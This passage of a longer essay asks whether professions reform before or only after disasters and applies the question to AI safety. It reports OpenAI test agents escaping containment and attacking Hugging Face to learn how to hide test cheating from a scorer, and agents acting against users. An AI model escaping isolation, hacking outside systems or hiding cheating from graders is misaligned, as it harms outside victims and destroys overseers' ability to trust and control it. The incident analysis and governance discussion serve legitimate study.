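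Voters give politicians a reason to wait until after a disaster to spend money on it. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared disaster spending in American counties with the votes cast there in presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on relief, but not where it had spent more on preparation. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. The government was spending roughly $3 billion a year on relief and $200 million on preparation. On these figures, a president who moved $100 million from relief to preparation would prevent about $1.5 billion of damage but could expect to lose votes.

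The $15 figure is a rough estimate because it depends on which disasters happened to strike in those years. Scientists also do not stand for election, and one who finds a danger early may win respect from colleagues who understand it. But the head of a company or laboratory has a problem similar to the president's, because people can see that a product was cancelled but not the accident it would have caused.

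Chatham House's study of AI governance, by Wilkinson and colleagues, looks at three past crises and at what governments did afterwards:

- The financial crisis of 2007–08 wiped out more than $2 trillion in assets. Governments responded with stricter rules for banks and a new international board to watch the financial system.
- WannaCry, a malicious program that locked computers until their owners paid, infected more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries within a day in May 2017. It cost the British health service £92 million, although Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally.
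- COVID-19 officially killed more than seven million people, and estimates of the true toll run from 19 to 36 million. It produced little durable international machinery for dealing with the next pandemic.

The deadliest of the three crises therefore led to the weakest international reform. Wilkinson and colleagues explain this by arguing that reform is more likely when the cause is clear, the harm falls on all the major powers alike, people trust the relevant experts, and institutions that can act already exist. The financial crisis met all four conditions. During the pandemic, governments argued about where the virus had come from, and the World Health Organization could not enforce anything.

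These conditions seem plausible, but the study also describes an agreement that governments reached without a sudden disaster. American officials drafted the agreement, to phase down a group of refrigerant gases called hydrofluorocarbons, years before other governments were ready to accept it in 2016. Wilkinson and colleagues use this example to show the value of having a draft ready.

### Why lists of reforms favour disasters

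Historians have little to write about when people prevent a disaster. Kelsey kept thalidomide out of American pharmacies, and she became famous for it because the drug had injured thousands of children elsewhere. If every country had refused to approve it, her decision would have been one more rejected application, and nobody would list it among the great reforms of medicine.

A list of past reforms can greatly overstate how often reform follows disaster. Suppose that 100 professions each have a dangerous practice. Fifty give it up early and have no disaster. Of the fifty that continue, 20 have a disaster and then reform. Historians record all 20 of those reforms but only five of the early ones.

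| | Reforms that happened | Reforms that historians record |
|---|---|---|
| Before a disaster | 50 | 5 |
| After a disaster | 20 | 20 |
| Share that followed a disaster | 29% | 80% |

Most of the reforms in the example came before any disaster, but someone who read only the history books would conclude that professions nearly always wait for one. Real historians may miss more or fewer quiet reforms than in the example, and nobody knows how many such reforms there have been. The weaker claim that professions mostly change after disasters may be true, but a list of famous reforms is poor evidence for it.

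Early action is also hard to recognise as a success. In the 1990s programmers realised that many computers stored only the last two digits of the year and might fail when 1999 became 2000. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. Some people concluded that the repairs had worked. Others pointed out that countries which had spent much less also had few problems, and called it a false alarm. The same doubt applies to recombinant DNA. People who want to show that early restraint works therefore have few clear successes to cite, and some of the cases they do cite may have been precautions against dangers that never existed.

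The opposite error may also occur, because scientists are proud of Asilomar and often retell the story, while few people remember the many warnings that a profession ignored and that never led to a famous disaster. Disasters after which nothing changed are probably under-represented too. A fair test would start from a list of known dangers, chosen without regard to what happened next, and record whether and when practitioners acted on each.

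### Four conditions for early restraint

The scientists who held back over recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria had four advantages: few people could do the work, the scientists could name the experiment to stop, little money was at stake, and they had a safer way to continue. Two successes are too few to prove that these conditions matter. By comparison, heritable genome editing also had a clear experiment to avoid and little money behind it, but thousands of laboratories could edit DNA, and one person ignored the warnings. AI research only partly meets the four conditions.

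In 1974 a small group of biologists personally knew most of the people they needed to persuade. Machine learning is a far larger profession, and its biggest conference draws well over 10,000 people. But only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, and they need large data centres that are hard to hide, whereas He Jiankui needed only a small team to edit human embryos. The number of people who have to agree about these models may therefore be closer to that of 1974 than the size of the profession suggests. It would grow as training became cheaper.

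Berg's committee could describe in a sentence or two each kind of experiment it wanted to stop. AI researchers would find this harder. A single training run can produce a model that both writes software and helps an attacker break into a computer, and developers often discover what a model can do only after they have trained it. Some proposals, including the researchers' own calls for a pause, would limit the size or ability of new models. Such limits are easy to state but don't reliably track danger, because better methods can make a smaller model more capable. Particular uses, such as giving an AI system control of nuclear weapons, may be easier to name.

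Far more money is at stake in machine learning than was at stake in recombinant DNA research in 1974. Genentech, the first company built on recombinant DNA, was founded in 1976, so the scientists who paused in 1974 were mainly giving up time and the chance to make discoveries first. Wilkinson and colleagues cite an industry estimate that the largest computing companies would spend $527 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026 alone. A pause would threaten those investments and the savings of many researchers who own shares in their employers. Financial interests can also be a reason for caution, but the nuclear companies realised only after Three Mile Island that they could lose their plants if there were another accident.

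Biologists could go on studying genes in weakened bacteria, and they can still make mirror proteins without making a mirror cell. AI developers have partial safeguards, such as training models to refuse dangerous requests and testing them on isolated computers, but the escape of OpenAI's test models in July 2026 showed that isolation can fail. Nobody has yet found a version of the most capable AI that, like the weakened bacterium, is useful for research but harmless if it gets out. In 1975 Curtiss's group knew what it had to make, and making it took about a year. AI researchers who asked their colleagues to stop today could not say what would have to be built before work resumed, or how long that might take.

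## Near misses and small disasters in AI

The escape of OpenAI's test models in July 2026 killed nobody. Ten weeks after the company admitted responsibility, President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed an agreement about AI safety. If a small event can prompt some of the moral reckoning that Hiroshima prompted among physicists, a profession may be able to change course with few or no victims. Whether this happens depends largely on who hears of the event and how they interpret it.

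### Two nuclear near misses

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union nearly went to war over Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. After President Kennedy revealed the missiles on television, people in many countries feared a nuclear war for six days. Soviet forces shot down an American plane and killed its pilot, but neither side used a nuclear weapon. The following summer the two governments agreed to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and, with Britain, banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. They had made no similar agreement in the seventeen years between Hiroshima and the crisis. The crisis was probably not the only reason for these agreements, because diplomats had been negotiating a test ban since 1958 and the public had begun to worry about fallout.

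The false alarm that Stanislav Petrov dismissed in 1983 may have been as dangerous. But the Soviet government kept it secret, and the public heard about it only in the 1990s, after the Cold War had ended and too late for it to serve as a warning.

### Eight conditions for a warning shot

Researchers who want an immediate halt to frontier AI development have proposed eight conditions for a warning shot that leads to effective action:

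1. **Likely.** The event has to be plausible, given what AI can do, or there is no point in preparing for it.
2. **Timely.** It has to come while people can still prevent something worse. An AI system that had copied itself beyond its developers' reach would be very persuasive, but perhaps too late. A severe pandemic might keep governments too busy to deal with AI while companies went on developing it.
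3. **Visceral.** The event has to make an impression. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of an American fuel pipeline, and drivers queued for petrol. Hackers who cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians in 2015 did something technically harder, but few people abroad remember it.
4. **Sudden.** People need to experience the event at about the same time. They get used to harm that grows slowly.
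5. **Unexpected.** People who fully expected an event have no reason to change their minds when it happens, like the Los Alamos physicist who was already nearly certain that the bomb would work.
6. **Attributed to AI.** People have to believe that AI caused the event.
7. **Followed by a backlash.** The event has to make people want to restrain AI development. After an AI-assisted cyberattack, companies can argue that defenders need better AI.
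8. **Matched by an available response.** Somebody has to have a workable policy ready, and advocates in a position to promote it.

Some of these conditions conflict. A larger event is more visceral but more likely to come too late, and an event that is likely enough to prepare for may surprise nobody. If the eight conditions were independent and each had a 70 per cent chance of being met, all eight would be met about 6 per cent of the time. They are not independent, though, and an event that meets only five or six might still do some good.

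The sixth condition concerns what people believe, correct or not. An event could therefore work as a warning shot because everyone misunderstood its cause. That would help a campaign to stop AI, but it would be a poor way for a profession to learn what its work does.

### How people interpret a near miss

A near miss is both a failure and an escape, and people can learn from either. In an experiment described in *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011), Catherine Tinsley, Robin Dillon and Peter Madsen asked business students, NASA staff and space contractors to judge an imaginary manager who had launched a spacecraft without investigating a possible design flaw. In one version the launch went well. In another the flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft survived because the sun happened to be in the right place. In a third the spacecraft was lost. Participants rated the manager about as highly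 after the lucky escape as after the trouble-free launch, although the escape had shown that the flaw was real.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked participants to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm or stop and protect it. Everyone was given the same odds of a serious wheel failure, but some also learned that rovers had come through earlier storms undamaged. Roughly three-quarters of that group drove on, compared with about one in eight of the others. The near misses made the same odds feel less dangerous.

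*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) shows that the way a near miss is presented can reverse this effect. The experiments involved hurricanes, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling, and included people with real experience of such hazards. People took fewer precautions when they saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that had not happened. When they saw it as a disaster that had almost happened, for example because a tree had crushed a neighbour's car, the effect disappeared and they became more willing to protect themselves. The decisions were mostly about imaginary situations. A company with money and a reputation at stake may be even more inclined to see an escape as a success.

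It can be reasonable to be reassured by a long run of near misses, but a careful person would also count the failures that occurred in them. Suppose a company tests a dangerous model behind two barriers, and harm follows only if both fail. The company thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the first barrier is strong, meaning it fails in 1 per cent of tests, and a 10 per cent chance that it is weak, meaning it fails in 20 per cent. The second barrier fails one time in ten. In the first test, the first barrier fails and the second holds.

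| What the company learns from the test | Chance that the first barrier is weak | Chance of harm in the next test |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 10% | 0.29% |
| Only that no harm occurred | 9.8% | 0.287% |
| That the first barrier failed | 69% | 1.4% |

A company that records the failure should judge the next test to be nearly five times as dangerous as it judged this one to be, whereas recording only the outcome would make it very slightly more confident.

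### What followed the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The harm was small compared with what an attack on a hospital or a bank might have done.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI found evidence against its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

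In a 37-page report published on 26 August, OpenAI admitted that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It said it had begun to watch its agents' written reasoning and actions more closely and was strengthening the isolation of models under test. Forlini points out that OpenAI left out the instructions its researchers had given the agents, and that Hugging Face's own report contained more technical evidence.

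The report of an outside inquiry appeared the same day. OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, to conduct the inquiry. Neither took payment. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and focused on the week from 7 to 13 July. They did not examine earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's systems, the company's investigation or its planned remedies.

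METR had asked for much more a few weeks earlier. It wanted independent investigators to be able to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data, and it expected a full investigation to take weeks or months. The terms of the August inquiry excluded one of METR's questions, whether a developer's remedies would deal with the cause. Critics objected that OpenAI had set restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. Some wanted investigators to have powers like those of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which does not need an airline's permission to investigate a crash.

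METR thanked OpenAI for the access, which included about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and called the inquiry an "excellent precedent". It had said earlier that a narrower first investigation could give the public basic facts sooner. The inquiry corrected an important error in early reports, which had said that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. The investigators found that the agents could already produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how to hide their cheating from the automatic scorer. This makes the criticism of the terms more serious, because three people needed only six days to overturn the usual explanation of one week's events, and nobody independent had checked the rest.

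Many people treated the attack as a near miss. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) called it a warning shot and reported that researchers thought better security alone would not prevent similar incidents. One of the investigators wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get".

Yet METR had documented 44 incidents in May in which agents from several leading companies had acted against their users' intentions, sometimes by escaping from test environments. These seem to have alarmed far fewer people than the July attack. One likely reason is that a company that discovers a failure on its own computers can describe it as a problem found and fixed. OpenAI could not do this in July because the attack had an outside victim, Hugging Face, which announced the break-in first.

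*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. This resembles the engineer's unheeded warning before Three Mile Island.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of checks for companies that train and release frontier models:

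- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended;
- an internal team to make sure that the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board to oversee all of this.

The Accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves, though its text leaves open the possibility of making the measures law. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that self-policing deserved so much trust and mentioned the recent hacking incidents. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, also quote Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, who wanted legal liability, regulation and a change to the race between companies.

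The companies set no deadlines in September, but Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that they set some in December. By 31 December each is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The commitments are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

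OpenAI's changes to its monitoring and the two August reports clearly resulted from the attack on Hugging Face, since they were about it. The attack very probably also influenced one part of the Accord, the statement that companies should ensure that their models do not hack systems in unintended ways. But Mascellino connects that wording with disclosures by three signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta had reported an incident of its own.

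The case for attributing the whole Accord to the incident is weaker. Basu describes the Accord as Washington's response to a run of AI safety failures. Rugaber and colleagues say the meeting was meant to address Americans' fears about AI, and it also dealt with local opposition to data centres. They add that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to take them. In the same months, AI employees published their letter about slowing development and a researcher's resignation attracted wide attention. Trump might have called the executives together even without the attack, though the Accord's text would probably have been different.

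The Accord also does nothing to slow AI development. On the morning he signed it, Trump promised never to "stifle" the technology. The attack therefore met the last of the eight conditions better than the seventh. Audits were available, and companies could accept them without giving up their plans, so most of the pressure for restraint led to better checks. The nuclear industry's inspections after Three Mile Island were also mainly checks, but they came to matter because a government regulator could keep a failing plant closed. No American regulator had that power over the companies that signed the Accord.

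### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children. The American military was using Maven, a Palantir system that uses AI to help find and select targets. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing American officials attribute the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but by late November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

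Palantir denies there is any evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Dario Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026).

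These accounts do not completely contradict one another. Software can work as designed and still present an old target list quickly and convincingly. A human can make the final decision but have little time to question it, since 1,000 targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, although many officers share the work. Armies bombed schools by mistake long before they had AI, so the deaths alone don't show whether AI made a difference. To find out, investigators would have to ask whether officers working more slowly from the same intelligence would also have struck the school.

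The strike was sudden and horrifying, and it killed many people, while the attack on Hugging Face killed nobody. But the strike does not clearly fit the definition of a visible disaster, because people cannot agree on whether to trace it to AI. They can blame the military intelligence, the officers or the war itself, and each explanation may be partly right. OpenAI, by contrast, admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. A technology can contribute to many deaths without people ever blaming it for a disaster, particularly if the evidence is secret and those who hold it have reasons not to publish it.

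It is also harder for people to take responsibility for a harm when they cannot tell whether their work contributed to it. An engineer who helped train Claude cannot find out from public evidence whether the model had anything to do with Minab. Otto Hahn, who felt personally responsible for Hiroshima, knew that his discovery had been necessary for the bomb.

### Whether people should rely on a warning shot

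Companies and officials did more in the ten weeks after the attack on Hugging Face than they had in response to the 44 earlier incidents. This gives some support to Wilkinson and colleagues and to Stuart Russell, who expect a crisis to make action possible. It also suggests that the crisis need not be a catastrophe. Some campaigners for a halt think no disaster is necessary. They argue that politicians can usually wait for a disaster before acting because their own lives are not in danger, but that they would act on AI once they understood that an AI catastrophe could kill them too.

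Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect much less from warning shots. In *Will there be warning shots?* they argue that a superintelligent AI would not make a clumsy takeover attempt that left people time to respond. Any earlier disaster would therefore come from a weaker system, and people could easily draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might say that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they had to hurry to build an AI that could defend against pandemics.

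They also doubt that AI developers could learn enough from a failure. After a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers understood their spacecraft well enough to identify the probable cause and redesign the craft. Six of the next seven attempts to land on the moon succeeded. AI developers cannot find the cause of a failure by inspecting a model's parameters, so they retrain the model until it misbehaves less often. The inquiry into the July attack is a partial exception because investigators learned a good deal about the agents' reasons from what the agents had written, though they did not establish how training had produced those reasons.

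Yudkowsky and Soares's main historical example is COVID-19. Experts had warned about laboratory leaks for years, and a pandemic that might have started with one should have been enough to end the riskiest research on viruses. In August 2025, they observed that such research continued largely unrestricted. This is weaker evidence now, since the United States barred federal funding for much of that research in July 2026. But the policy took more than six years and covers only one government's funding.

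Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a small disaster might lead to a strong response. American officials who already wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq used the attacks of 11 September 2001 to do so, although Iraq had little to do with them. Politicians already worried about superintelligence could use a minor AI disaster in the same way. This example is uncomfortable for anyone who wants a warning shot, because people with a plan can exploit a shock even if the plan is not a sensible response to it.

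The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) gives some idea of what would change sceptics' minds. Forecasters who doubted that AI would cause an existential catastrophe put the chance at about 0.1 per cent. They expected to raise that only to 0.25 per cent if escalating AI incidents killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage, but to 1 per cent if independent evaluators found that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. These sceptics expected to find a demonstrated capability more persuasive than a large number of deaths, presumably because they already believed that accidents could kill people but doubted what AI would be able to do. However, the group was small, and people are poor judges of how they would feel after 100,000 deaths.

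Garton Ash doubts that even a catastrophe would unite rivals. The arms race after Hiroshima supports his view, though the Cuban crisis counts against it. The evidence from September 2026 is mixed. The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents, a little like the 1963 direct line between Washington and Moscow. But a week later, Rugaber and colleagues report, Trump said he had not wanted to do more with China "because we're leading". In 1962 each side had just seen that both could be destroyed. But a disaster that hurt only one of two rivals might make the other feel that it was winning.

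### The moral objection to hoping for a disaster

Some people who fear AI hope that a small disaster will happen, rather than merely expecting one. An expected-value calculation can make this hope seem reasonable. A disaster that killed 10,000 people but reduced the risk of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save eight million lives in expectation, counting only people now alive.

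The 10,000 never agreed to die so that others could learn, and most of them would probably have had no part in building AI. The hope also assumes that people cannot understand a danger until someone has died of it. That assumption is insulting, and it is doubtful because biologists gave up trying to create mirror bacteria without any deaths.

Someone could privately hope for a disaster while working hard to prevent one, but hopes affect what people notice and how hard they try. A safety researcher who thought a small disaster would be useful would have a reason to leave a small hole in a company's defences, and anyone who died because of it would have been killed by negligence. The calculation also gives poor support for hoping for a disaster. If governments responded by racing to build defensive AI, and that raised the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected number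 of deaths would rise by eight million, on top of the 10,000 killed in the disaster. The tenth of a point is invented whether the risk rises or falls, and nobody knows which is more likely.

A warning can be given without victims. In 1945 Franck's committee proposed a harmless demonstration of the atomic bomb, although it worried that this might also start an arms race. Staged demonstrations of dangerous AI carry a similar risk, because they show rivals what is possible. Reports of near misses are safer when they describe how a safeguard failed without giving instructions for defeating it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) uses as its model the formal systems in aviation, healthcare and industry that collect data on near misses as well as accidents, so that investigators can study single cases and look for patterns across many.

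METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of near misses. In American aviation, pilots have sent confidential reports of their mistakes to NASA since 1976, and in return the authorities usually waive penalties for unintentional violations. AI companies get no such protection for reporting their mistakes. OpenAI, which nine states were suing by October 2026, has an obvious reason not to disclose its near misses.

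## What machine learning researchers have done without a catastrophe

Machine learning researchers were discussing the dangers of their work long before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), organised a panel on the field's long-term future. Its members met in February 2009 at Asilomar, a site chosen to recall the biologists' conference there in 1975. The biologists had met to discuss particular experiments, which they had already stopped, but the AI panel had nothing comparable to stop. Most of its members doubted that machines would rapidly improve themselves or that people would lose control of them on a large scale. The panel recommended research on understanding and checking the behaviour of complex systems, and proposed no restrictions. Horvitz later endowed a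 project at Stanford to study the effects of AI for a hundred years.

### Early precautions, 2019–2024

In February 2019, ten years after the panel, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several plausible paragraphs from a short prompt. The company withheld the full version because people might use it for fake news, spam or impersonation. It first released a version less than a tenth of the size, and later two larger ones. In August two recent graduates of Brown University released their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released the original in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

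Some researchers called the delay a publicity stunt. The company certainly gave up little by waiting, and the graduates' copy showed how easily outsiders could reproduce a model it had withheld. Releasing models in stages still became common. In 2020 OpenAI let customers use its next model, GPT-3, only through its own computers, which allowed it to cut off abusers and charge for access. Since then, it has been hard to tell whether companies restrict access as a precaution or for ordinary business reasons.

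In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, tried to make every author think about harm by requiring each paper to include a statement of its broader impact, good and bad. Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of the statements and found that they varied widely in how specific they were and how they dealt with harms. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all the accepted papers and concluded that authors had needed clearer guidance and better incentives. Only 13 of more than 9,000 submissions went to ethics reviewers, and the conference rejected four of those on ethical grounds. In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist, and authors could satisfy either requirement without changing their research.

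Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies most of modern AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. He told *The New York Times* that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with the normal excuse that "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." He used to answer people who asked how he could work on something dangerous by paraphrasing Oppenheimer's remark that scientists go ahead with whatever is technically sweet, but by then he had stopped. Hinton accepted some responsibility more openly than almost anyone else in the field, and he changed what he did, although he was 75 and thousands of other people already knew his methods. He has campaigned since then, with a larger audience after he won a Nobel Prize in 2024, while Google has continued to build larger models.

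Later that month Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not commit them to any action. It probably helped to make the subject respectable, and in November governments held their first summit on AI safety, in Britain. An earlier letter had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading company paused training.

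Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote in a 2024 letter that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns", The Hill reported. They asked the companies to stop forbidding criticism about risks. Six of the 13 stayed anonymous.

### What researchers believe

Katja Grace and colleagues ran the best-known survey of researchers' beliefs in the autumn of 2023. They wrote to people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 replied, a response rate of about 15 per cent. Different respondents got different versions of the question about extinction.

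| What probability do you put on… | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| advances in AI wiping out humanity, or leaving people powerless in a way that is about as lasting and serious? | 5% | 16.2% |
| the same outcome, caused by human inability to control future advanced AI systems? | 10% | 19.4% |
| future AI advances causing the same outcome within the next 100 years? | 5% | 14.4% |

The answers in the second row are odd because the researchers who read about losing control of AI gave a median twice as high, even though losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction and so cannot be more probable than extinction from AI by any route. They probably gave a higher figure because a definite mechanism made the outcome easier to imagine. Since a few extra words can double the median, it is not a precise forecast, but a profession that thought the idea absurd would be unlikely to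 give either figure.

In a survey by Grace and colleagues, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Worried researchers may have been more likely to respond. If nobody who ignored the survey would have given such a high figure, the 38 per cent would fall to about 6 per cent of everyone contacted. Overall, 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

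A survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers by a group at University College London seems to contradict these results. Few of the researchers mentioned extinction in their answers to its open-ended questions.

Both surveys could be accurate. Suppose every researcher thinks AI has a 5 per cent chance of causing extinction and a 60 per cent chance of flooding the internet with lies. Asked for the probability of extinction, they would give a median of 5 per cent, but asked to name the most important risk, they might all name the lies. The closed question measures how likely people think something is once they consider it, while the open question measures what they think of unprompted, which is probably a better guide to what is on their minds at work. But some people may leave extinction out of an open answer because it sounds foolish, and a closed question makes it easier to admit the worry.

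In an AAAI survey published in 2025, about 70 per cent of the 475 respondents opposed halting research on artificial general intelligence until people knew how to control it fully. Most of them also doubted that current methods would lead to such systems, which would make a halt seem premature. In another survey published that year, Severin Field found that 78 per cent of 111 AI experts thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek power and avoid being shut down. Both surveys predate the events of 2026, and the researchers may well think differently now.

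### The letter of 28 July 2026

A week after OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for anyone to understand or control. They asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" as AI research becomes automated.

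Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the ability to pause later, with support from somebody outside the companies, rather than a pause now. The letter also does not specify what the tools would be, and one signatory from Meta commented that the meaning of pacing needed to be much clearer.

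The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list of signatories in *Pacing the Frontier* on the first day, when it had 867 names and 267 anonymous entries. Anthropic had 533 signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The total passed 1,200 the next day, and within a week the programmer Simon Willison reported 1,324. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes an estimate, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. These figures include sales staff and recruiters, and Zvi notes that the best-known researchers signed at a much higher rate. Those who signed included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

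OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, so signing it took less courage than the 13 employees had needed two years earlier. Signing may have taken more courage at Meta. Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival companies' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" on the same day that the signature of Meta's chief scientist appeared, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

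The signatories held different beliefs about the danger. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Both could sign because the letter asks only for preparation. This helped to attract signatures, but it also means that the 1,134 signatories do not necessarily expect a catastrophe. Nate Soares, in comments that Zvi quotes, thought the wording far too soft. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge's chance of collapsing was small or very large, the authorities would close it at once, and the engineers would look bad if they began a joint statement by praising the better commutes it might bring.

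The letter expresses more belief in the danger than responsibility for it. It attributes the danger to "intense competitive pressure", and many of the signatories' comments describe a race that nobody in particular started. Swante Scholz of Google came closer to accepting some responsibility, writing that "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" that make catastrophe more likely. Geoff Penington of OpenAI admitted that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, and now rather wished they were harder to find.

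### Why no company wants to slow down alone

In February 2026 Anthropic had dropped a promise to stop training its models if their abilities went too far beyond its safety measures. Semafor reports that one executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The signatories gave the same reason for turning to the government. Game theorists call this problem a prisoner's dilemma, and a table with invented numbers shows how it works. In each cell, the first number is how good the result is for company A, and the second is the same for company B.

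| | B slows down | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A carries on** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows down, A gets 4 by carrying on and 3 by slowing down. If B carries on, A gets 1 by carrying on and 0 by slowing down. So A does better by carrying on, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both carry on and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by slowing down together.

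An outside authority could change this by fining any company that carries on. With a fine of 2, carrying on is worth 2 instead of 4 if the other company slows down, and −1 instead of 1 if it doesn't, so slowing down is the better choice in both cases. But the fine works only if somebody can tell who has carried on. Anthropic raised this problem in June, when it proposed a pause that each company could verify. It wrote that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" (Quartz, 2026) and that whoever quietly continued could take the lead. The request for technical and governance tools can be read as a request for ways to detect companies that secretly carry on.

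"They could just stop," wrote one critic, the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky, quoted by The Next Web. The table can also support his view if a company that carries on endangers itself, because it may lose control of its own model. If this danger lowers its payoff by 2, the numbers change exactly as they did with the fine, so the company should slow down without waiting for a treaty or for its rivals. A company that thinks its own work might kill everyone, including its own staff, cannot use the prisoner's dilemma as an excuse unless it also believes that stopping would hardly reduce the danger.

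Many people in the companies seem to believe that if one firm stopped, another would soon build much the same thing, since several are only months apart. This may be true, but every firm can make the same argument, as Hinton did about his own work. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no actor is "willing" to stop alone, which is more accurate than saying that none is able to.

A company could also choose something between racing and stopping by publicly promising to slow down on the day its main rivals did. It would lose nothing if they refused. American competition law makes agreements between rivals risky, as two signatories mention, but a government could remove that difficulty. China is a harder problem. The economist Christian Catalini asked why it would wait if the American companies slowed down, and the letter's call for an international effort sets a goal but does little to answer him. John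 Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed the letter but also wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

### What people gave up themselves

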